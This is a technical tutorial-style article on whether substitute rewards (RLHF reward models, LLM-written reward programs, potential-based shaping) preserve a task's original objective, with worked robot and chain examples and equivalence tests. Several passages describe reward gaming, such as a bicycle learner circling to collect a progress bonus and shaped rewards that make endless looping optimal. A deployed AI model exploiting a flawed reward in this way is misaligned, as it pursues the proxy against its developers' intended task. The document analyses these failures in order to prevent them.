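# Replacing a task reward with a learned reward model or an LLM-written reward program: when the original objective is preserved

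## What it means for a substitute reward to preserve the objective

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, in the later stages of their training, the large language models behind chatbots.

The *task reward*, which defines the original objective, is often a poor thing to train on. A robot that earns one point only when it reaches its dock gets no signal of progress until it happens to arrive. If the aim is for people to like a chatbot's answers, someone has to read them, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human feedback prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So developers train on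 a *substitute reward*, used in place of the task reward or on top of it. A substitute preserves the objective if doing well on it amounts to doing well at the task, which can be defined precisely in several ways.

### A robot with three routes

A reinforcement-learning problem has states (the situations the system can be in), actions, and a rule for how each action leads from one state to the next. A policy π gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Each step yields a reward. The return of a run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the average return of policy π, and an optimal policy has the highest J. The *policy ordering* is the ranking of all policies by J.

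A delivery robot chooses once, at the start, among three options. It can take the direct corridor and dock on its second step, take the side corridor and dock on its fourth, or park permanently and never deliver. The task reward is 1 for docking and 0 for everything else, with discount factor γ = 0.9. The direct route returns 0.9, the side route 0.9³ = 0.729, and parking 0. *Regret* is the task return lost by using the policy trained on the substitute instead of the best policy for the task, so a robot that always takes the side corridor has a regret of 0.171. The table gives the return of each option under the task reward and three possible substitutes.

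| Route | Task reward | Task reward doubled | Task reward, minus 1 on entering the side corridor | Task reward, plus 0.2 on entering the side corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Side corridor | 0.729 | 1.458 | −0.271 | 0.929 |
| Park | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Where substitutes come from

A *reward model* is a neural network that scores outputs. Developers train it by showing people two outputs and asking which is better. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, contractors compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and a network learned to give the higher total to the clip that people chose. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps.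 Developers fine-tune the language model on example answers, collect pairs of answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one, and fit the reward model so that differences in its scores predict the labels. The Bradley-Terry model turns each difference into a probability. Developers then train the language model to maximize the expected score minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of the *reference policy*, the model from which this stage starts.

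A *generated reward program* is executable code that a language model writes from a description of the task and the simulator's variables. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write such programs for robot arms and simulated walkers, and fed error messages back to it until the code ran. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) added a search. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate programs, each program is used to train a policy, a fitness function scores the policies, and GPT-4 revises the best program using the training statistics. Each search runs for five rounds.

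One of the Eureka programs, for a robot hand that turns an object, computes the reward as a weighted sum: 0.5 times a term for closeness to the target rotation, plus 0.3 times a term for the fingertips' distance from the object, minus 0.2 times a penalty on fast spinning. The sum does not include the success signal. The penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, which is almost certainly unintended. This is a small example of *plausible-sounding but incorrect* reward code, which *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) lists among the open problems.

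### Adding to a reward and replacing it

The term "reward shaping" covers two operations with very different guarantees. In the classical sense, the developer adds an extra term F to the task reward R and trains the policy on R + F, but still measures performance by R alone. The added term can lead the policy away from the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 bicycle-riding experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress, and the learner circled repeatedly to collect it instead of riding to the goal. However, one form of added term, called potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

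The other operation discards the task reward and trains on a learned or generated one. RLHF with a reward model does this, and so do most generated reward programs. Bahrpeyma puts the two operations in separate classes (his own, not standard vocabulary) and restricts the shaping theorems to the additive one. For a replacement, invariance with respect to the original task is undefined without an explicit construction that links the two rewards. The literature's terminology does not make this distinction clear. *Text2Reward* is subtitled "Reward Shaping with Language Models" and opens by citing the classical theorem, but its policies train on the generated program, which the theorem does not cover. RLHF does add a KL penalty, but to the reward model's score, not to the task reward.

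Replacing a reward R with a substitute R′ is equivalent to adding the difference R′ − R to the original. This makes it possible to test a substitute by computing the difference and checking whether it has a form that preserves the objective. In classical shaping, the developer chose the difference and knows its form. With a replacement, nobody chose the difference, and if R has no formula, nobody can compute it.

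### Four strengths of preservation

The strongest requirement on ordinary return is the *same policy ordering*, which means that the task reward and the substitute rank all policies the same way. For example, doubling the task reward preserves the ordering. When the ordering is the same, any policy change that raises the substitute return also raises the task return, so the guarantee covers partially trained policies as well as optimal ones.

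The next condition is that the substitute has the *same optimal policies* as the task reward. With a penalty of 1 on the side corridor, the direct route is still the best, but parking now ranks above the side corridor. A training run that finds the optimum loses no task return. A run that misses it and ends at parking gets a task return of 0, where the side corridor would have brought 0.729. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note that practical algorithms often have no guarantee of finding the global optimum, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering. For someone who needs only the optimum, a slightly weaker condition called *optimum preservation* is enough. It requires every policy that is optimal under the substitute to be optimal for the task too, but allows the substitute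 to rule out some equally good policies.

Two rewards have the *same KL-regularised optimum* if they lead to the same policy when training includes the KL penalty. That policy trades off reward against closeness to the reference policy, so it earns less than the maximum task return even when the two optima match exactly.

*Bounded regret* is the weakest of the four. A bonus of 0.2 on the side corridor makes the wrong route optimal, but the resulting loss in task return is 0.171, or 19% of the gap between the best and worst possible task return. A bound is useful only if it is well below that gap, because no policy can lose more than the whole gap.

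The list omits numerical closeness because it doesn't show whether two rewards order policies the same way. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, points out that a reward and a large positive multiple of it are far apart but order all policies alike. A tiny positive multiple of a reward and the negative of that multiple are almost equal but order policies in reverse. Meeting any of the four criteria also doesn't guarantee that training will go well. Gupta and colleagues (2023), as cited by Bahrpeyma, found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance, although the optimal policies were the same.

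### Why the KL-regularised case needs its own test

Two rewards with the same policy ordering can have different KL-regularised optima. As *REAL* (2026) notes, training for language models commonly treats a whole answer as a single action, so the robot's three routes can stand for three answers to one prompt. Suppose the reference policy picks each route with probability one third, and β = 0.3. The KL-regularised optimum reweights the reference policy by the exponential of reward divided by β. Under the task reward, the optimal policy takes the direct route 62% of the time, the side corridor 35% and parking 3%. Under the doubled reward, the figures are 76%, 24% and 0.2%. Doubling the reward keeps the ordering the same but changes the optimum, because it has the same effect as halving β.

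In this example, constraining the policy less does no harm, and the average task return rises from 0.81 to 0.86. It can do harm when the reward model is flawed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the penalty as preventing the policy from drifting away from the outputs on which the reward model is accurate. A substitute with inflated scores weakens that protection, and comparing policy orderings would not reveal the problem.

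The general results agree with the arithmetic. Positive rescaling never changes the policy ordering, as the *STARC* paper by Skalse and colleagues notes. The invariance paper by Skalse and colleagues proves which reward changes preserve the optimum under entropy-regularised training, which amounts to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, and rescaling is not one of them. Rafailov and colleagues show that the optimum is preserved under a *prompt-only shift*, which adds the same amount C(x) to the reward for every response to a prompt x. For example, adding 5 to all three routes changes none of the percentages above.

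The implication fails in the other direction too. If the reference policy never parks, the KL-regularised optimum never parks either, whatever reward the substitute gives for parking. A substitute that gave a reward of 5 for parking would preserve the regularised optimum but not the ordinary one. A developer therefore has to know whether training will be KL-regularised before choosing a test.

### Which objective is the original one?

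All of these definitions compare a substitute with a task reward, so they depend on identifying the task reward, which is easy to get wrong. The robot benchmarks used in Eureka have a fitness function for each task and a dense reward that researchers wrote by hand as a learnable substitute for it. Ma and colleagues found that a few of their generated programs correlated negatively with the hand-written rewards but produced much better policies as measured by the fitness function. Anyone who treated the hand-written reward as the original would have rejected those programs.

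Some objectives are *computable*, such as whether a simulated cube is on the stack, whether code passes a test suite, or whether an answer matches its label. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) frames reward design this way, as a search for the reward whose trained policy gets the highest fitness. Computable objectives allow the strongest guarantees. The task reward and its substitute are both explicit functions, so it may be possible to prove an exact relation between them. Where none holds, developers can run the trained policy and measure its task return. Selecting rewards by fitness, as in Eureka, is a measurement of this kind. It shows how well the chosen policies did, but does not prove what another training run with the same reward program would find.

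Other objectives are *known only through preference data*. Nobody can write down what makes a good answer, but people can choose between two. Theoretical work then assumes that a hidden reward generates the choices, and its theorems depend on this assumption. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), for instance, starts from a target reward with values between 0 and 1 and a reward model fitted to answers sampled from the reference policy. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the data are unlimited, comparisons determine the hidden reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which does not change the KL-regularised optimum.

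Both conditions matter. Skalse and colleagues point out in their invariance paper that human choices reveal how much better one outcome is than another only through the assumed pattern of human error. Perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. For the robot, the order direct, side, park does not settle whether a coin toss between the direct corridor and parking is better than the side corridor for certain. (The coin toss is worse, at 0.45 against 0.729.) Real data are also finite and come from particular policies. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is evidence about the reward model only on the distribution they came from, and optimisation moves the policy off that distribution, as the *STARC* paper warns.

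Regret against the hidden reward can be measured directly only in a staged experiment. Christiano and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind. They took tasks with a known reward, hid the reward from the learner, and used it both to answer the comparisons automatically and to score the resulting policy. This tests the method, but not the assumption that real people have such a reward.

Finally, some objectives exist only in words. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instruction to make a four-legged simulated "ant" lie down. Judging from videos of 100 runs, they put the success rate at 98%. But the instruction didn't specify which way up the ant should lie, and in a separate feedback experiment a user who watched the result had to add that the torso should be "top down, not bottom up". Before that remark, nothing determined which orientation the reward program's optimum should have. Theorems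 about preservation relate one function to another, so they don't apply when the original objective is only a sentence, however carefully the program is written.

Christiano and colleagues say that when a task has no reward function, the remaining option is to watch the behaviour and ask people about it. They add that these are the tasks where their method would be useful in practice. People's judgements can also override a formula. When Ma and colleagues let a person steer the reward program for a running humanoid with written comments, the resulting policy ran a bit slower than the one from the automatic search, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

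A developer can also turn a description in words, such as "lie down", into one of the other kinds of objective by writing a success test for the ant's height and orientation or by collecting comparisons of videos. Theorems can then be proved about the test or about the reward assumed to underlie the comparisons. People still have to judge whether that test or reward captures "lie down".

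## Testing for an exact relation between two rewards

When the task reward and its substitute can both be computed and the environment is known, an exact test can show whether they rank all policies the same way. The test developed from a 1999 theorem about reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell.

### Why potential-based shaping is safe

A potential function Φ gives each state a number. Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from a state s to the next state s′.

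In the delivery robot example, a plain bonus of 0.2 for entering the side corridor made the wrong route optimal. Suppose the developer instead sets Φ to 0.222 at the first position in the side corridor and to 0 everywhere else. Entering the corridor still earns 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2, but the next step, out of that position, reduces the reward by 0.222. Because this reduction comes one step later, it is discounted to 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.2. It cancels the bonus, and the side corridor has its original return of 0.729 again.

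The general proof is the same bookkeeping. Over a run of T steps, the shaping terms add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})).

Every potential in the middle of the run appears twice, with a plus sign for the step that enters the state and a minus sign for the step that leaves it. These pairs cancel (the sum "telescopes"), leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Every policy's return from a given start state then shifts by exactly −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its start state, so the differences in return between policies don't change, and neither does the policy ordering.

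The argument doesn't require Φ to be a sensible estimate of anything, so a potential that is high in all the wrong places still preserves the ordering. Potential-based shaping also rules out the failure seen in the bicycle experiment. As Bahrpeyma points out, individual steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

The limits on Φ matter only when there are infinitely many states. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the example of an agent that walks away from zero along the integers, in either direction. In this example, any reward is the potential shaping of some Φ, because Φ can grow as fast as γᵀ shrinks. The leftover term then never vanishes, so the guarantee fails.

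### Why no other added term is safe everywhere

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. A developer who knows nothing about the environment can guarantee that an added term F never changes the optimal policies only if F is potential-based. Jenner and colleagues proved a stronger version.

If F is safe for every task reward, it is safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so every policy must still be optimal when F is the only reward. In an environment where the agent can choose any route, all routes from a state s must then collect the same discounted total of F, because otherwise a policy that took a poorer route would not be optimal. Let −Φ(s) be that total. A route from s consists of one step to some state s′ followed by a route from s′, so −Φ(s) = F − γΦ(s′), which gives F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

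The original proof allowed any state to follow any other, but a designer may know more than that. For example, someone training a robot in a grid of rooms may not know where the walls are but does know that the robot can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues show that even with such partial knowledge, potential shaping remains the only safe addition, as long as the agent might be able to choose between any two states that could come next.

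The converse applies only to shaping terms that must be safe across a whole family of environments and for every task reward. As Bahrpeyma notes, this is weaker than claiming that every useful shaping term must be potential-based. A developer with one environment and one task reward has a wider choice of shaping terms.

### What equal ordering allows in one known environment

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in an environment with known transition probabilities, two rewards order all policies alike exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and what they call S′-redistribution. The related *STARC* paper, which uses the same theorem, assumes finitely many states and actions and excludes states the agent can never reach.

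Redistribution over next states changes the reward for individual outcomes of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 80% of the time and jams 20% of the time. The task reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it jams, for an average of 0.8. A substitute reward is 0.5 if the door opens and 2 if it jams. It rewards failure four times as much as success, but its average is also 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The robot decides only whether to push, so the two rewards give it the same incentives. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for transitions that never happen.

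The equivalence depends on how often the door opens. If someone oils the hinge so that the door always opens, pushing earns 1 under the task reward and 0.5 under the substitute, and a robot choosing between this door and a detour may choose differently under the two rewards. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping or rescaling stay equivalent under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. Equivalence through redistribution can fail when those probabilities change, so a developer who relies on it has to repeat the test whenever the environment changes.

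### Running the test

The theorem translates into a set of linear equations. First average each reward over next states, which gives r(s, a) for the task reward and r′(s, a) for the substitute. This step removes any redistribution. Then look for a scale k and a potential Φ such that, for every state s and action a,

r′(s, a) − k·r(s, a) = γ·(average of Φ(s′) after taking a in s) − Φ(s).

The system of equations has one unknown for each state, plus k, and one equation for each pair of a state and an action. With two or more actions in most states, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so a solution is unlikely to exist by chance. If a solution exists with k above zero, the two rewards order all policies alike. Otherwise, they rank some pair of policies differently. This includes the case where one reward ties two policies and the other does not.

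The test can also be run without solving for Φ. In the *STARC* paper, Skalse and colleagues put each reward into a standard form, a table of how much the agent gains or loses in each state by taking each action once and then returning to a fixed policy. Any policy works, as long as it is the same for both rewards. Potential shaping and redistribution don't change the table. The two rewards order policies the same way exactly when one table is a positive multiple of the other.

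For the robot with three routes, parking can serve as the fixed policy. Parking returns 0 under all the rewards considered earlier, so the gains at the start equal the returns of the three routes. The robot has no other choices to make. Doubling the task reward doubles all three returns, so the doubled reward passes with k = 2. The penalty and the bonus each change the return of the side corridor but leave the direct corridor at 0.9. Neither set of returns is a multiple of the original, so both rewards fail.

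If the transition probabilities are unknown, a developer can still try to show quickly that F is not potential-based. Jenner and colleagues compare F's discounted totals over two different two-step routes with the same start and end. These totals must match if F is potential-based, so a single mismatch rules that out. An even simpler check is whether F depends on the action when the states before and after it are held fixed. Any such dependence, which is usual for a penalty on motor effort, also rules out potential shaping. Both checks apply to the plain difference between the rewards, with k fixed at 1, so a substitute that fails them could still be equivalent through rescaling or redistribution.

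The test determines only whether the two rewards are exactly related. When transition probabilities are estimated from samples, the equations will rarely balance exactly, even for equivalent rewards. The size of the mismatch is not itself a bound on lost return, which requires a properly constructed distance between rewards.

### A failed test does not show that the optimum moved

Two of the robot's substitutes failed, but only the bonus moved the optimum. The penalty merely swapped the two worse routes.

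The theorem concerns the whole ordering of policies. Skalse and Abate separately characterise the rewards that share the same optimal policies, which form a much larger set. In effect, one can choose any new value for each state, then set the rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount. In the robot's case, the side corridor may fall short by a little or by a thousand.

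This freedom exists because the task reward is fixed. With one particular task reward, an added term can keep the optimal policies without keeping the full ordering of policies. Jenner and colleagues show that the two requirements are the same for a term that must be safe under every task reward.

Some shaping methods preserve the optimal actions without requiring the bonus to be potential-based. Bahrpeyma describes one by Forbes and colleagues (2025) that corrects an exploration bonus with the learner's own value estimates, so that optimal actions stay tied for best and all others stay strictly worse. The method requires the additional assumption that training converges only to stable policies.

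The larger set is hard to use as a test, because checking whether a substitute belongs to it requires knowing which actions are optimal under the task reward, and someone who knows that has little need for a substitute. The linear equations don't require this knowledge, so they are useful for certifying a substitute. If a substitute fails them, the next step is to check which policies it ranks differently from the task reward.

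### A three-state chain and its missing case

The telescoping proof assumed a run that never ends, but most training runs do end, and a published check shows that this difference is easy to miss.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proposes using a language model's progress scores as the potential. It states the invariance result for endless runs, then checks it numerically on a small example. The agent starts in state s₀. The action "forward" takes it from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, where the episode ends. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and returns it to s₀. Finishing gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

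There are four deterministic policies. Going forward twice gives a return of 0.9. Going forward and then choosing "stay" produces an endless loop with rewards 0, −0.1, 0, −0.1 and so on, for a return of −0.09 / (1 − 0.81), or about −0.47. The other two policies never leave s₀, and each has a return of −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

Hounwanou and colleagues compute the best policy under four potentials: zero everywhere, one everywhere, a "sign-flip" potential, and an "adversarial" potential with values 10 to 20 times the size of the base reward. Going forward twice is optimal under all four. They report shaped returns of 0.90, 0.71, 1.40 and −5.05, and attribute the shifts in return to −Φ(s₀) plus a vanishing remainder.

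However, the remainder γᵀΦ(s_T) has not vanished. With a potential of 1 everywhere, a shift of −Φ(s₀) alone would give a return of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but the reported figure is 0.71. That figure follows if the terminal state also has potential 1 and the shaping stops there. The shaped reward is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on the first step and 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9 on the second, so the return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71. The difference of 0.81 between the two returns is the remainder with T = 2.

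The adversarial case fits the same pattern. The paper's table doesn't list the individual potentials, but a start potential of 10 and a terminal potential of 5 give 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 − 10 = −5.05. (With a terminal potential of zero, the start potential would have to be 5.95, an odd number to choose and too small for the stated range.)

If the terminal state has potential c and shaping stops there, the return from finishing is 0.9 + 0.81c − Φ(s₀). The loop never reaches the terminal state, so its return is −0.47 − Φ(s₀) for any c. The table leaves out −Φ(s₀), which is common to both.

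| Terminal potential c | Finish | Loop (forward, then stay) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.95 | −0.47 | Finish |
| 1 | 1.71 | −0.47 | Finish |
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.47 | Finish |
| −1 | 0.09 | −0.47 | Finish |
| −2 | −0.72 | −0.47 | Loop |
| −10 | −7.20 | −0.47 | Loop |

When the terminal potential c is below −1.70, the optimal policy for the shaped reward is to keep walking up to the finish and turning back forever. None of the four checks can have used a terminal potential that low, because this loop would have been optimal. Their adversarial potential was large, but in this chain the sign of the potential matters more than its size at the terminal state, where no later step cancels it.

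Even a simple bonus for staying alive can produce a negative terminal potential. Suppose a developer adds a constant b to the reward for every step. In an endless run this is harmless, because it is potential shaping with Φ = −b / (1 − γ) in every state. In the chain it has the same effect as setting c = −10b, so a bonus of 0.2 per step gives c = −2, which is enough to make looping optimal.

### Two ways to repair the ending

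The usual fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The reward for the last step into the finish is then 1 − Φ(s₁), the leftover term is zero, and every policy's return shifts by −Φ(s₀) again. Bahrpeyma credits the condition to Grześ (2017). *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential added by the one before it, and that at the end of an episode there is no next transition to do so.

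Alternatively, the developer can let the run continue in an absorbing end state, which the agent never leaves and where the task reward is zero, and keep applying the shaping term there. Each further step adds γc − c = −0.1c. Discounted to the start of the chain, these terms sum to −0.81c, which cancels the surplus exactly. Each policy gets the same total under either repair, and the zero potential is easier to implement.

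The linear test enforces this condition if it includes an equation for the end state. When both rewards are zero there, that equation is 0 = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₂), which forces Φ(s₂) to be zero. For the shaped reward from the check with potential 1 everywhere, the equations for both actions in s₀ and for "forward" in s₁ then give k = 1.43, Φ(s₀) = 0.57 and Φ(s₁) = 0.53. With these values, the shaped reward for "stay" in s₁ should be −0.15, but it is −0.2, so the test fails even though the optimal policy has not changed. If the shaped reward is built with a terminal potential of zero instead, all the equations hold, with k = 1 and Φ(s₀) = Φ(s₁) = 1.

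When Φ is a trained network, training does not make it zero at the end of an episode, so the code has to set it to zero there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) defines the potential as zero in terminal states and as a network output bounded between 0 and 0.9 elsewhere. Because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 in its tasks, the upper limit keeps the reward for the final step positive. In the chain with Φ = 1 and a zero terminal potential, the final step would give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. Finishing would still be optimal, but the learner would get no immediate reward for it.

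Episodes that stop at a time limit need the same care. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that an episode may end in a state with any potential, and that this can change the optimal policy. If the time limit is part of the task, the potential has to be zero when time runs out, or at least the leftover term must not depend on what the agent did. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the last state isn't terminal, and the learner should estimate the return it would have collected if the episode had continued.

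That paper nevertheless keeps the terminal potentials rather than setting them to zero. In a task that rewards only the goal, setting them to zero gives all unsuccessful episodes from the same start the same total return, however close to the goal they ended. Keeping the terminal potentials preserves that information and may speed up learning. This is reasonable for someone who cares more about learning speed than about the exact optimum, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

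### Almost every inexact substitute contradicts the task somewhere

A substitute that fails the test ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the task reward, unless one of the two rewards is trivial and gives every policy the same return. This follows from a 2022 theorem by Skalse and others, which the *STARC* paper by Skalse and colleagues restates. A nontrivial substitute that fails therefore can't be merely coarser than the task reward, tying some policies that the task reward separates but never preferring the worse of two. Policies here include stochastic ones, which choose their actions with some probability.

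Comparing two rewards only on deterministic policies can miss a disagreement between them. Suppose a substitute gives the robot a return of 1 for the direct corridor and 0 for both the side corridor and parking. It never reverses the task reward's ranking of any two of these routes. But a robot that tosses a coin between the direct corridor and parking gets 0.5 under the substitute, while one that always takes the side corridor gets 0. The task reward ranks these two policies the other way, giving 0.45 to the coin toss and 0.729 to the side corridor.

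A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the average rewards, so each reward defines a direction in which the return rises fastest, unless it gives every policy the same return. Near a policy that gives every action some probability, small changes can move the frequencies in any direction that the environment permits. If the two rewards define different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. No such change exists if the directions are the same or if one of the rewards has no direction.

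The chain also contains an example. With potential 1 everywhere and no repair at the end, the four deterministic policies keep their original order, so checking only those would not reveal a problem. But the order changes for a policy that steps forward from s₀ 3% of the time, otherwise stays there, and always finishes once it reaches s₁. Its task return is −0.55, worse than the loop's −0.47, but its shaped return is −1.36, better than the loop's −1.47.

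Both of these policies are poor, and a training run that finds the optimum ends at neither. The theorem proves that a contradiction exists but doesn't show that training will encounter it. It also doesn't apply to choosing from only a short list, such as five saved versions of a policy, because an inexact substitute can still rank all five correctly.

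## Swapping one reward model for another in KL-regularised RLHF

RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action, so there are no later states for a potential to assign values to. The exact test then depends only on how the two reward models score responses to the same prompt.

### The optimum and what it reveals about the reward

For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise its average reward r(x, y) minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues derive the solution in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, so the objective equals −β times the average of

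log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ].

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to 1 over responses. Let Z(x) be its sum. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is smallest, at zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

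The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

If two reward models have the same optimum for the same β and reference policy, the first term is the same for both, so their scores differ by β log Z′(x) − β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Conversely, adding C(x) to every score multiplies every weight by exp(C(x)/β), and dividing by Z(x) removes that factor. So two reward models have the same KL-regularised optimum exactly when they differ by a prompt-only shift.

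The condition applies to every response with a positive probability under the reference policy. A language model gives some probability to almost any string, so this includes gibberish that nobody will ever sample. The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network can't represent every distribution, but a reward shift that depends only on the prompt still doesn't change which policy is best, since it changes the objective of every policy by the same amount.

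Splitting the response into tokens doesn't loosen the condition. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) treats generation as a sequence of steps whose rewards add up, and proves that a shift that depends only on the first state, the prompt, doesn't change the optimum.

### Two responses with scores 1 and 0

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring response with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Scores of 6 and 5 lead to the same policy. Scores of 2 and 0 raise the probability to 0.881, as does halving β with the original scores.

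A developer who knows that the new model's scores are k times the old ones can therefore multiply β by k and recover the old optimum. Fixing the amount of KL divergence instead of β makes this correction automatic. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, writes the problem as maximising reward subject to a KL budget. The solution has the same exponential form, but β is replaced by a multiplier chosen so that the KL divergence equals the budget. In the example, a budget of 0.111 gives 0.731 for both the original and the doubled scores. But the budget applies to the average KL divergence over prompts, and all prompts share one multiplier. If the new model doubles the scores on coding prompts only, the policy will diverge more on those prompts and less on others.

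Other increasing transforms can change more than the reward's scale. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) trains on the log-sigmoid of the reward, which flattens out at high scores. It turns rewards of 1 and 0 into −0.31 and −0.69, and the optimal probability of the better response falls from 0.731 to 0.594. A smaller β would undo this for two responses, but no single β can for three responses scored 0, 1 and 4, because the transform shrinks the upper gap from 3 to 0.30 and the lower one from 1 to 0.38. In the paper's helpfulness experiments, reaching the same range of KL values took KL weights from 0.081 to 0.222 for the raw reward and from 0.02 to 0.123 for the transformed one.

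Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so it uses only the order of the scores. In the example, best-of-2 returns the better response 75% of the time under all of these rewards. Two reward models can therefore pick the same response from any set of samples and still train different policies. *InfAlign* (2024) uses RLHF's sensitivity to the score values by transforming the reward before training, so that the trained policy does well under the sampling procedure used afterwards.

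### What comparisons can determine

Comparisons determine the reward at best up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability of preferring one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the shift cancels in the difference, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes. In their invariance paper, Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity a data source leaves in the reward with the ambiguity the reward's later use can tolerate. Here, both are prompt-only shifts.

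The shift becomes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts or combines several models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). The minimum, for example, may always come from the model with the lowest offset. The mean avoids this problem because averaging several prompt-only shifts gives another prompt-only shift. To fix the offsets, they add a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls the scores for each prompt towards zero. Zeng and colleagues mention fixing the score of one reference response instead.

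Two reward models trained on preferences are guaranteed to differ only by such an offset if the preference model is correct, the data are unlimited and the comparisons connect all the responses, but each of these conditions can fail.

The Bradley-Terry preference model can't represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this example and adds that a single reward may not summarise annotators who disagree. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a failure that can't be detected from the choices themselves. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a default leaning. Suppose attention is 1 and 73% of labellers choose a long response over a short one, which is a log-odds of about 1. The long response may be better by 1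 with no default leaning, or the short one may be better by 1 with a default leaning of 2 towards length. For any candidate reward, some set of defaults fits the choices exactly, so neither more labels nor a larger reward model can show which reward is correct.

Labellers who share the same values can still produce reward models with different optimal policies. If a hurried group chooses more randomly, halving the log-odds of preferring the better response, a Bradley-Terry fit gives a score gap of 0.5 instead of 1. The optimal policy in the two-response example then gives the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%.

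Too little data can leave the scores with no finite best estimate. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with B, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows. Ford published a condition in 1957 that rules this out, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) sets it out. The condition uses a graph with an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. A unique estimate, up to a prompt-only shift, exists exactly when one can follow arrows from any response to any other. Even then the estimate has sampling error, and some of that error will not be a prompt-only shift.

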